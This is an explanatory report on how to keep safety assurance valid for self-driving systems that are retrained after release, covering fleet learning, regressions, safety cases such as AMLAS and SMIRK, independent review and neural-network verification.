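# Assuring self-driving systems that learn and change in operation

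## How self-driving systems change after release, and what would justify trusting them

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving, without a human driver, within stated conditions. The best-known examples are robotaxis. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, was running a driverless ride service in 14 cities as of September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, about 51,000 a day, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

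Much of the software in self-driving cars is learned. For example, engineers train a neural network to recognise cyclists instead of writing rules for doing so. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train it on recorded examples until its output is good enough, and they continue training it after the cars are in service. When a company finds a weakness on the road, it collects more examples, trains the network again and sends the fleet a new version. Each fixed version that goes into service as a unit is called a release. The tests, crash record and regulatory approval of release n are, strictly speaking, evidence about release n, but passengers may already be riding in cars that run release n+1.

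### What counts as automated driving

Many cars on sale offer only driver assistance, in which the car steers and brakes while a human supervises and remains responsible. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the usual scale, which has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Driver assistance covers Levels 1 and 2, and anything from Level 3 upwards is an automated driving system (ADS). A person must still be ready to take over at Level 3, but not at Level 4, where Waymo operates. The level depends on the role that the designers gave the human, whatever the human actually does, so someone who stops watching the road with cruise control on still counts as the driver.

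*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rules for approving driver assistance from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), draws the same distinction. Only an ADS may let the driver disengage, because only an ADS can by definition manage every situation reasonably expected in its operating conditions without further human input. Assistance systems may fail to recognise some conditions, and UNECE expects the driver to compensate.

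A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is designed to drive. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles approves each operator's ODD. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the state's utilities commission, sets out an ODD that covers freeways, city streets, rural roads and car parks, at every speed limit and all hours of the day, and in all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when there is widespread snow or ice on the road, and it is limited to a mapped area. If a car meets conditions outside its ODD, the system should be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", which can mean pulling over somewhere safe.

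Evidence about a self-driving system can become outdated even when the software hasn't changed, because the system's ODD can grow. In November 2025 the department added further parts of Northern and Southern California to Waymo's ODD and let the company deploy a new vehicle, the Ojai. Changes like these can cause distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and the conditions in which it is used. Waymo reports that its technology transfers well to new places, but still validates it before each driverless launch.

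### Modular and end-to-end designs

In a modular system, separate components find objects in the sensor data, predict where they will go, plan a path, and turn the path into steering and braking. Each component produces output that a person can read, such as a list of vehicles with positions and speeds, and engineers can test each component separately. An end-to-end system is one large learned model that turns sensor input into a driving path or control commands, and its intermediate steps don't have to be in a form people can read.

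Waymo started with separate models for separate tasks, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turns green, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo calls this kind of design "modular spaghetti", says it is unmaintainable at scale, and argues for fewer, larger models.

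Wayve, a London company, takes the opposite approach. Its system learns from driving experience to turn sensor information into driving decisions, without relying heavily on detailed maps or hand-coded rules, IoT Insider reports. It drives Uber passengers in London with a trained, licensed driver supervising. The approach is attractive because it adapts quickly to new places. Wayve's Alex Kendall told Microsoft that the company had an unfamiliar Nissan driving around Tokyo within four months. James (2025), in *Wayve’s latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*, reported that the model drove almost as well on American roads as on British ones after 500 hours of extra US training data. These are the company's own figures, and they measure how quickly performance transfers, not how often the system fails dangerously.

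Waymo objects that failures in a pure end-to-end system are hard to diagnose. One of its executives told Axios that the best models still hallucinate and that a car has no refresh button. Waymo competes with the end-to-end developers, and its post does not compare the two designs' failure rates, so for now the objection rests on engineering judgement.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's current design, a large model whose parts exchange embeddings (lists of numbers with no direct human meaning) and can be trained together end to end. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in explicit form. A separate onboard layer checks every path the model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. This layer is a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the driving software during operation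 and can trigger a safe response. Waymo describes its monitor as AI-based too, so retraining could presumably change it.

An engineer who replaces the traffic-light component of a modular system knows to start retesting with that component and whatever uses its output. But when engineers train the components together, one round of training can change all of them.

### Fleet learning, on-vehicle adaptation and online learning

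In fleet learning, a company collects data from many vehicles, retrains the model centrally and sends out a new release. Each car's weights stay fixed between releases.

On-vehicle adaptation is more modest. The car itself adjusts a few parameters, such as a steering offset that corrects for a slightly misaligned wheel, while the main model stays fixed. This is useful because hardware ages. Even UNECE's definition of a sensor's detection range takes account of deterioration over the vehicle's life. The adaptation is also fairly easy to contain, because an engineer can cap the offset at a degree or two and test the car at both extremes.

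Online learning means that the driving model's weights change in the vehicle while it is in use. Two cars that were identical in the morning could drive differently by evening, and neither would match any version the safety team had tested. Engineers have done this on a small scale. NVIDIA's *Teaching a Self-Driving Car to Follow a Lane in Under 20 Minutes* describes a team that tried reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in a simple simulator, then used it to train a real car on a private road, with the calculations done on an onboard computer. The car was rewarded only for speed, and a run ended when the safety driver took control. The reward took no account of pedestrians or right of way, an omission that is workable on a private road but not on a public one. Later experiments have tried to set hard limits on this kind of learning.

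Commercial service in 2026 runs on fleet learning. Judging from its documents, Waymo does not appear to use online learning for the driving policy, the part of the software that chooses what the car does. The company never states outright that the weights on board stay fixed, but I think the inference is strong, because in both of its accounts the learning happens away from the car, and Waymo deploys an improved driver only after a safety review.

 

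*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) reports that Waymo's reviewers approve one specified configuration of hardware and software at discrete points in time. A car that rewrote its own driving weights between approvals would no longer be running what they had approved, regardless of what regulators would allow, so Waymo's cars probably do not do this. Wayve appears to work the same way. Driving Vision News (2026) reported after a test ride that the onboard computers log data for offline training. This inference does not extend to Tesla, Zoox and Baidu, which have their own development processes. Waymo also does not mention whether its cars make small on-vehicle adjustments.

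### One turn of the fleet-learning cycle

A hypothetical example can illustrate the steps Waymo has published. A car brakes hard on a clear road because a plastic bag has drifted in front of it. Nobody is hurt, but the car behind has to brake too.

The driving record goes back to Waymo, where an AI model called the Critic searches the logs and flags the stop as poor behaviour. Waymo uses a model because the fleet drives millions of miles a week, too many for people to watch, but it also draws on complaints from riders and residents. Software extracts the relevant recordings, and automatic labellers tag what is in them. Waymo then generates a better response to the same event, in this case perhaps slowing slightly and driving on, and uses it as training data.

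Retraining adjusts the weights so that the model's output moves towards the better response. Waymo's most capable models are too big to run in a car, so the company trains a large "teacher" and then a compact "student" that reproduces the teacher's behaviour and drives the car, a process called distillation. Any difference between the two is another way behaviour can change, so testing the teacher alone would not be enough. In a parallel loop, the driving model practises in simulation and receives rewards and penalties for its actions.

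Testing follows, much of it in closed-loop simulation, where the simulated traffic reacts to the car. Replaying the recording would be of little use, because the car behind would behave as it did in the recording whether or not the new software braked. The Critic checks that the fix has worked. Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria for the readiness review that comes next, including cybersecurity, collision avoidance and how often the cars hold up other traffic. If the reviewers find no unreasonable risk, the fleet gets the new release, in this industry usually by wireless download, and the cars start logging again.

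Waymo warns that without a discerning Critic the driving software risks "grading its own homework", but the Critic derives from the same underlying model as the driving model and the simulator, so all three may share blind spots. If the underlying model tends to mistake some rare object for a shadow, the driving model may miss the object, the simulator may never generate it, and the Critic may not flag the miss. Human experts and road testing give some protection, but neither of Waymo's posts includes figures that would let an outsider judge how much the blind spots overlap.

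### Why retraining is unlike a software patch

A retrained model reaches a car much as a security patch reaches a phone, but its effects are harder to trace. A patch edits particular lines of code, so engineers can list those lines, trace what depends on them and concentrate their tests there. Patches can still break things, sometimes badly, but the list narrows the search. Retraining can leave the code unchanged and alter only the model's weights, perhaps all of them slightly. Engineers can list those changes too, but the list is enormous and its numbers aren't labelled with what they affect, such as how the car responds to plastic bags, so it doesn't narrow the search in the same way.

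The bag again, in a toy model with invented numbers. Suppose the software brakes for an object whenever a score reaches 0.5, and computes the score from two measurements, each between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = w_1 \times \text{size} + w_2 \times \text{flutter}$$

In release n the weights are $w_1 = 1.0$ and $w_2 = 0.2$. The bag has size 0.5 and flutter 0.9, so it scores 0.68 and the car brakes. Gradient descent, the standard training method, lowers that score by reducing each weight in proportion to the measurement it multiplies. With a step size of 0.2, $w_1$ falls by 0.2 × 0.5 to 0.90, and $w_2$ falls by 0.2 × 0.9 to 0.02. The bag now scores 0.47, so the car drives on.

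| Object (size, flutter) | Score in release n | Score in release n+1 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bag (0.5, 0.9) | 0.68 | 0.47 | No longer brakes, as intended |
| Parked lorry (0.9, 0) | 0.90 | 0.81 | Still brakes |
| Distant pedestrian, standing still (0.54, 0) | 0.54 | 0.49 | No longer brakes |

The pedestrian does not flutter, and the new training data contained no pedestrians, but the same weight on size applies to both the bag and the pedestrian. This is a regression, a new release's failure at something the previous release did correctly.

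Engineers guard against this by mixing old examples into the new training data and rerunning old tests. A few pedestrians in the training set would have pulled $w_1$ back up. Real networks also have far more than two weights, so they can more easily treat bags and pedestrians separately. But these precautions can still miss a case that nobody thought to include, and examining the changed weights does not reveal it.

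So developers compare behaviour instead. The criteria that Favarò and colleagues describe include the predicted collision rate per million miles, split by severity, which reviewers compare with a human benchmark and with earlier releases. However, a release that prevents many common minor collisions but adds a rare, severe failure may still score better on most of these rates. Waymo also grades collision avoidance by groups of scenarios and sets a minimum score for each group, but a better result in one scenario can offset a worse one in the same group. Separate criteria for pedestrians and cyclists, and for high-severity scenarios, should catch some of these problems. Outsiders can't easily tell how many, because Favarò and colleagues don't give the passing thresholds.

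### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a way that people can demonstrate, verify and measure, a definition it takes from an international standard. People can trust a poor system because of good advertising, or lose trust in a good one after a single widely shared video of a crash. The forum, an intergovernmental body for transport policy, regards trust as the key factor in whether automated vehicles stay on the road and spread. It is therefore important to ask what that trust is based on.

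Calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do, is a more useful aim than trust alone. *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See, is the standard account. It argues that too much trust leads people to rely on automation where it cannot cope, and too little leads them to leave it off where it would have helped. Lee and See also consider how closely trust follows changes in capability over time, which they call temporal specificity. This matters a great deal for software that changes with every release. A driver who has watched an assistance system stop for pedestrians all year has decent grounds for trusting it to do so. After an overnight update, the car looks the same, and the driver has no way of knowing whether those grounds still hold.

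UNECE warns that the better an assistance system is, the more likely drivers are to expect it always to work, and the less they supervise it. An update that makes failures rarer could therefore make each remaining failure more dangerous, because fewer drivers would be watching when it happens.

Robotaxi passengers cannot supervise the driving, so their trust has to rest on other people's checks. Assurance means both justified confidence that a system has a stated property and the work of producing that confidence. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) defines "assurance uncertainty" as doubt about whether a safety argument is complete and valid, including whether it stays valid as the system, its surroundings and society's idea of tolerable risk change. The paper excludes end-to-end learning because it raised too many open questions. Wayve's end-to-end cars now carry paying Uber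 customers, though still with a supervising driver.

Which evidence for release n still counts for release n+1, and how much, depends on what the update changed. The brakes and sensors are usually the same. The review procedure may be too, and the runtime monitor may be if it hasn't been retrained. There is good reason to reuse evidence about these parts. The case for reusing evidence about how the learned model behaves is weaker. How much weaker depends on where the new weights make the car act differently, which nobody can tell by inspecting the weights.

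## Safety arguments and what an update does to them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Nuclear, medical-device and air-traffic regulators already require safety cases, and developers of learned driving software now use them too. They suit software that keeps changing because they record what each claim depends on. When a new release arrives, engineers can use that record to find the claims that are no longer supported.

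### The parts of a safety case

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with an imaginary detector that finds stop signs in camera images. The case starts from a claim, such as "this detector is safe enough for British roads". That claim is too broad to test, so the developer breaks it into narrower ones, for example that the detector finds stop signs early enough for the car to stop, and that it rarely reports signs that aren't there. The argument is the reasoning that connects the narrow claims to the broad one. The evidence supports the narrow claims, and might be a test report, a record of how people labelled the training images, or the minutes of an expert review.

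Every case also has assumptions. The distance at which the detector must find a sign depends on the car's top speed and how well it brakes on a wet road. If either figure is wrong, the car can run the junction even if the detector passes all its tests. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail even though its evidence is true. For a claim about British roads, "the test images came from Germany" is a defeater. The developer can answer it, perhaps by removing images of signs that Britain doesn't use, or can openly accept it as a remaining risk.

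Engineers usually draw a safety argument as a tree, often in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of boxes and arrows for claims, assumptions and evidence. Most of the reasoning in the tree is inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it, even though the tree can look like a proof. For example, a detector that found all 10,000 test signs may miss the next one. The reader of a safety case therefore has to judge how strong the evidence is and how hard anyone has looked for defeaters.

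### What the standards add

The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a broken camera or a short circuit. But a learned system can be dangerous even when nothing is broken. For example, its network may fail to recognise a pedestrian against a low sun.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers this gap under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and test the hazardous scenarios they know about. They then search for unknown ones and estimate how likely the car is to meet any they haven't found.

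ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a safety lifecycle that runs from AI-specific hazards, through the quality and coverage of the training and test data, to monitoring in use. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers whole automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4 and is the most useful ISO document on updates. The activities Chen and colleagues draw from it for a change after release include assessing the impact, rerunning regression tests, verifying the system again and updating the safety case.

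UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition came out in 2023, is built around the safety case. A company that follows it must argue that the whole autonomous product is safe, work through lists of topics and known pitfalls, submit the case to independent assessment, and monitor safety performance indicators after release. The standard does not prescribe a design or a maximum crash rate.

These standards set high-level requirements but leave the hard part to each organisation, which must work out how to collect the evidence and how to argue that there is enough of it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about ISO 21448.

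### AMLAS, stage by stage

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to fill in that detail for a single learned component. Its six stages run alongside development, and each produces part of the safety case. The stop-sign detector shows how they work, although its figures are illustrative.

In the first step, scoping, engineers start from a danger to the whole car, here a missed stop sign, and work out what the detector must do to prevent it. They might ask how many signs a careful human driver misses per 1,000 miles, how many signs the car will pass in that distance, and how far away it must begin to brake. Paterson and colleagues conclude that the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent one in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true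 position.

The car sees each sign in many frames, so a 5% miss rate per frame may be less alarming than it sounds. If misses were independent, the chance of missing a sign in five consecutive frames would be 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. But misses may well not be independent, because a branch that hides the sign in one frame probably hides it in the next.

The second stage restates these requirements in terms that suit machine learning. Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs. The detector must reach it across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign. Engineers then have to show that a detector scoring 0.90 meets the three original requirements, since the combined score can be high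 even if the detector is weak on one of them.

Third, the data must be relevant to the place of use, complete across the listed conditions, accurately labelled and balanced between types of sign. In the example, the data had too few images of heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones. The team also divides the data into a training set, a set for the developers' own tests, and a verification set that the developers must not use.

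In the fourth stage the developers train many candidate models, test them and record the reasons for each choice. Several may meet the requirements, but some may miss fewer signs while others raise fewer false alarms, so the developers have to choose between those errors. The fifth stage is verification, which has to be independent of development. The verification data should be deliberately hard, with combinations such as fog, low light and a half-hidden sign.

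Deployment is the last stage. The car's computer may need a compressed version of the model with less precise weights, so the team repeats its tests on that hardware. The team also records the assumptions that someone will need to monitor once the car is in service. Paterson and colleagues apply this stage to later updates as well as to the first release.

AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning (training on labelled examples) that takes place away from the vehicle. The York team says that reinforcement learning, which Waymo also uses, needs further work.

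### SMIRK, a complete public example

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that they built for the purpose and published with its code, data and safety case. SMIRK provides Level 1 driver assistance and exists only in a simulator. Its operational design domain is limited to a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the safety case has 34 parts, including requirements, data sets, logs, test results and arguments.

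When the radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a learned detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An out-of-distribution monitor then rejects the image if it differs too much from the training data. If the monitor accepts the image and the detection satisfies a few common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians must be on the ground, the car brakes as hard as it can.

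SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if it is about to hit a pedestrian. It can fail by missing a pedestrian or by "ghost braking", braking hard for something else. The team rated a missed pedestrian as more severe, but noted that the driver can still brake in that case. The driver has no chance to counteract ghost braking.

The team generated 4,928 simulated scenes with eight human figures, and 100 with geometric shapes such as cones and spheres. The detector trained on only three of the figures, all adults. The verification data used three it had never seen: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers from Infotiv, who had taken no part in developing the model, led the verification. These were the main results:

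| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

On its own, the detector made twice as many false detections as the limit allowed. The monitor fixed this by rejecting every geometric shape, but it also rejected people. The number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927.

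Across all distances, the monitor added 2,762 misses, of which 2,546 involved the construction worker and only 13 the businesswoman, probably because his work clothes looked unlike anything the three training figures wore. The overall miss rate stayed below 7%, so the requirement still counts as met. On a real road, the misses added by such a monitor would disproportionately involve people who work in traffic.

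The requirement in the last row of the table originally allowed up to 1% of five-frame sequences to contain more than one miss, but the results use a limit of 3%. With the monitor on, 2.3% of sequences fail, so SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the original one.

With the monitor, SMIRK misses about 2% of pedestrian images within 80 metres. If these misses were independent, about 0.4% of five-frame sequences would contain two or more. The actual share is six times as high, so misses tend to cluster, and a per-frame rate makes the system look safer than it is.

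The team also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions so that every pair of conditions was covered. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for a geometric shape in the 13 scenarios designed to make it do so. This is good evidence for the claim as the team framed it, for one release on one simulated road. The team says nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

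### What survives retraining

Suppose the team now fixes the construction-worker problem by adding him to the training data. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) note that current practice would require repeating all of AMLAS, because the effects of retraining are so hard to predict. To keep the effort in proportion to the change, they propose transfer assurance, which means keeping some parts of the safety case fixed and reassessing only the rest.

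Before the first release, while building the original safety case, engineers set up a monitor for each assumption that could stop being true. When a monitor raises an alert, or a developer wants to improve the model, people assess how the change affects the argument. They then plan the retraining and the new assurance work together, so that the choice of what to retrain also limits what they have to recheck.

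Sometimes the model need not change at all. The SMIRK team could exclude roadworks from the operational design domain, and then only the scope of the safety case would need an update. Picardi and colleagues offer no worked case of retraining, but applying their idea to SMIRK gives roughly this:

| Part of the case | After retraining with the construction worker |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis, braking requirement, operating conditions | Stands, if the car's task and roads are the same |
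| Tests of the conventional code, such as the radar calculation | Stands, if nobody has changed the code |
| Requirements for the data | Stands, but engineers must check the new images against them |
| Detector's confidence threshold | Choose again |
| Detector's test and verification results | Regenerate |
| Monitor and its results | Retrain and regenerate, because it learned from the same data |
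| Verification images of the construction worker | Replace |
| Simulated braking tests | Rerun |

The team can easily overlook the need for new verification images. Once the construction worker is in the training data, a good result on him shows only that the model has learned this one figure. To support a claim about unfamiliar clothing, the team needs someone the model has never seen. A company with a large fleet has the same problem. Each failure that engineers add to the training data improves the next release, but they can no longer use that failure as independent evidence.

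Picardi and colleagues hope to save more work through transfer learning, in which engineers freeze some layers of a network and retrain the others. They suggest that old data and frozen layers may not need new assurance work. This is reasonable for the data, since accurate labels stay accurate, but less convincing for the layers. A frozen layer still turns the same image into the same internal numbers, but the retrained layers may turn those numbers into a different final output, which determines whether the car brakes. An end-to-end system whose parts train together may not have any frozen layers.

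The York researchers acknowledge they do not yet have a strategy for partly assuring a model that learns incrementally. Transfer assurance is therefore a sensible way to sort the evidence and can save engineers from repeating a hazard analysis, but it does not yet justify skipping tests of how the new model behaves.

### Tying claims to what happens on the road

Assumptions can also fail when the software stays the same. In a dynamic safety case, which Denney, Pai and Habli proposed in 2015, engineers keep updating the argument with data from operation. A safety performance indicator makes this practical by attaching a measurement with a threshold to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the company has evidence that the claim is false and must re-examine it, even if nobody has been hurt.

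In an example from Picardi and colleagues, a classifier is right 87% of the time about one kind of object, and the safety case assumes that the vehicle meets such an object every 10 hours. The classifier should make a mistake about once every 77 hours (10 ÷ 0.13). If the vehicle moves to an area where these objects are twice as common, it will make a mistake about every 38 hours, even though the model hasn't changed. An indicator that counts encounters would reveal the increase in encounters before an accident did.

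But the count comes from the classifier's own output, so if the classifier starts to miss the objects, the count falls and the road seems safer. Picardi and colleagues therefore suggest checks that draw on other information. A moisture sensor can show that the fog is thicker than the safety case allows. If the camera reports a 30 mph sign while GPS places the car on a British motorway, the sign is probably a false detection. A pedestrian who vanishes between two frames points to a fault in the software.

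Companies can also watch for events that tend to come before accidents, such as emergency stops. These are much more common than crashes, so a change in their rate shows up sooner. This is useful after an update, when companies have no field data on the new release. Older data still helps show how often cars meet a given situation, but not how the retrained model handles it.

An indicator can only test a claim that someone thought to write down. Paterson and colleagues mention a prostate cancer diagnosis AI in clinical use, whose safety case was built on AMLAS. One hazard that emerged was a correct diagnosis accompanied by a map that marked too little of the tissue. The design team hadn't identified this hazard and had to revisit the hazard analysis. Field feedback like this depends on people noticing and reporting anything odd, as well as on thresholds.

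Much of the work of maintaining a safety case is clerical, and researchers have recently proposed automating it. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) attach machine-readable labels to each claim. A label can hold the condition to monitor, the minimum confidence score (for example, 0.95) and the cost of regenerating the evidence. If the score drops below the minimum, the claim reopens. After an update, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then plan how to replace the missing evidence, starting with the claims that matter most for safety or cost least to check.

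Only the design phase of this scheme exists so far, for an illustrative robot that patrols a nuclear store. When the results from one of the scheme's two verification tools change, a plug-in rewrites the matching part of the argument. Engineers still link the other tool's results by hand. The robot is an easier subject than a car because the team has an explicit model of its behaviour, with defined states such as "patrol" and "caution", and a computer can check that model exhaustively. For a retrained driving network, almost every claim about its behaviour would probably have to be sorted under "uncertain". Automation would identify those claims quickly, but engineers would still have to run all the tests again.

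### Wayve and driving models that take instructions

AMLAS and SMIRK deal with a single component that has one job. An end-to-end system has no separate pedestrian detector to write requirements for, so its developers have to build the argument differently. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at Wayve, tried to build such an argument for Wayve's system using Assurance 2.0, a method from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Assurance 2.0 makes defeaters a formal part of the diagram and requires a "side claim" to justify each step in the argument.

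The most important step is at the top of the argument, where Chen and colleagues replace the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe with the claim that it meets all its requirements. The side claim is that those requirements are complete and correct. For a car on open roads, much of the case depends on this side claim, because any danger that the requirements leave out is a defeater for the whole case.

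Below that, the team divides the work into requirements, testing and the period after release, then divides those three parts into 15 stages. For each stage, they ask about the people, tools, methods, materials and organisation involved, and how anyone knows that each is good enough. This produces at least 150 smaller cases, which they record in 15 spreadsheets.

The paper includes excerpts from three of the 15, and their evidence is almost entirely about process. None of it shows how the car drives. The evidence that suitable people carry out the testing is their CVs and a check of their qualifications. The evidence for the claim about fleet learning is a document that describes the technique and an audit of that document. The three spreadsheets have columns for claims and evidence but none for defeaters, the feature that distinguishes Assurance 2.0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that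 their qualitative measures are insufficient for complex evidence and that they need more quantitative ones.

Most of this evidence, such as the test manager's CV and the audited procedure for updates, would still apply after a retraining, but only because it has so little to do with any particular release. A company with good testers and sound procedures is more likely to catch a regression, which is a reason for some confidence, but somebody still has to test each release and put the results in the safety case. The study shows that engineers can organise a very large argument about an end-to-end system. It is still unclear whether the finished argument would justify putting the car on the road.

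*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) addresses a newer hazard, dangerous instructions given to the car. A vision-language-action (VLA) model drives using camera images and instructions in ordinary language, so a passenger might tell the car to reverse when there is a child behind it. The paper presents two reusable argument templates, one for the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for the claim that it accepts safe ones. It applies both to SimLingo, a research model that drives in the CARLA simulator.

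To fill in the templates, they listed nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing, and worked out what a dangerous instruction could lead to in each. Ordinary hazard analysis covers only what can go wrong, so they added "safe events", the expected results of obeying a reasonable instruction. A car that refused every instruction would be useless, and could be dangerous if it ignored a request to stop.

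The same instruction can be safe on an empty road and deadly on a busy one, so the model has to assess the situation each time. Yu and colleagues don't report how often SimLingo does this correctly. Their templates set out the evidence a developer would need, but the top claim, that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, still lacks it. One reason they give for accepting safe instructions is that the car would otherwise collect too many penalty points, a concern about the simulator's scoring that has no counterpart on a real road.

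### Who checks the argument

Developers usually write their own safety cases, and they want to release the product. This invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Chen and colleagues cite Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, who criticizes engineers for sometimes writing the argument to document decisions they have already made.

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a British Nimrod, a military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. The safety case gave them false confidence in an aircraft whose design was already dangerous.

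One remedy is independent assessment, which UL 4600 requires and which the SMIRK team did on a small scale by having a separate company handle verification. SMIRK also shows why outsiders need access to the details. Any reader can find the figures for the construction worker and the two versions of the five-frame limit because the team published everything. But the project's industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what. A company with a commercial product has more to lose, and may show its safety case only to an assessor it pays.

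Independence doesn't guarantee a good review either. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, which Haddon-Cave also criticised. Frequent updates make review harder, because the fleet may be running a later release by the time a thorough assessment is finished. An assessor can partly deal with this by examining the update process, but then has to trust the company to follow it each time.

Assurance 2.0 offers a different remedy, requiring developers to search for reasons why they might be wrong, called defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby's goal is indefeasible confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. Retraining produces such information, so for a learned system the goal only makes sense for one release at a time. Listing defeaters also works only if someone thinks of the right ones. A developer who is sure that the monitor is an improvement may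 never write down "the monitor might reject construction workers". Yu and colleagues point to several experiments that used large language models to suggest defeaters, which could at least widen the search.

Field data is harder for the author of a safety case to dismiss, because the events happen whether or not the argument predicted them. But the company still chooses what to measure and where to set the thresholds, and a loose threshold can hide a problem in service just as it can in a test report. Field data also comes only after the new release is on the road, so a mistake in the argument can put people around the car at risk before the company can learn of it.

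## Mathematical proofs about learned driving functions

A test shows what a network does with one input. A proof can cover a whole set of inputs, including ones nobody has tried, and engineers can finish it before a release reaches the road. Proving that a system has a stated property is known as formal verification. For a neural network f, the statement to prove usually looks like this:

$$\text{for every } x \in X, \quad f(x) \in Y$$

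X might be every image that differs only slightly from a certain photograph of a stop sign, and Y might contain only the answer "stop sign". Any input in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample and refutes the statement.

### A proof about two neurons

Suppose a tiny network reads one number, x, the car's distance to the right of the lane centre in metres (negative if the car is to the left). Its output, y, is how much the car should slow down, in metres per second. The network has two neurons of a common type, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

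$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \quad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \quad y = h_1 + h_2$$

We want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. We can compute interval bounds by passing the whole range through the network at once. Since x lies in [−1, 1], $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie in [0, 1], so their sum lies in [0, 2]. This bound is correct but doesn't prove the claim, because 2 is more than 1.5. The calculation allows both neurons to equal 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

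Splitting the range at zero solves the problem. If x is in [0, 1], then $h_2$ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is in [−1, 0], then $h_1$ is 0 and y is again at most 1. The two halves cover every input, so the property holds.

In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) explain why this gets harder in larger networks. A neuron is unstable if its range of possible inputs spans zero, as both neurons' ranges do here before the split. Each unstable neuron makes the bounds looser, and the looseness compounds from layer to layer. The bounds never leave out a possible output, so a proof based on them is valid, but they may be too loose to prove a property that is true.

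### What computers can handle

With n unstable neurons, there are up to 2ⁿ cases to check. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem is this hard because a ReLU network can encode a given logical formula, with inputs that stand for true-or-false variables and an output that reaches 1 only if their values satisfy the formula. A verifier that was always fast could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula can be satisfied.

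However, the worst case may not be typical. The main test in *Reluplex* was on ACAS Xu, a prototype that tells aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each of its networks has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In this year's annual contest for verification tools, three tools each settled all 186 ACAS Xu properties, with a limit of about two minutes per property, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

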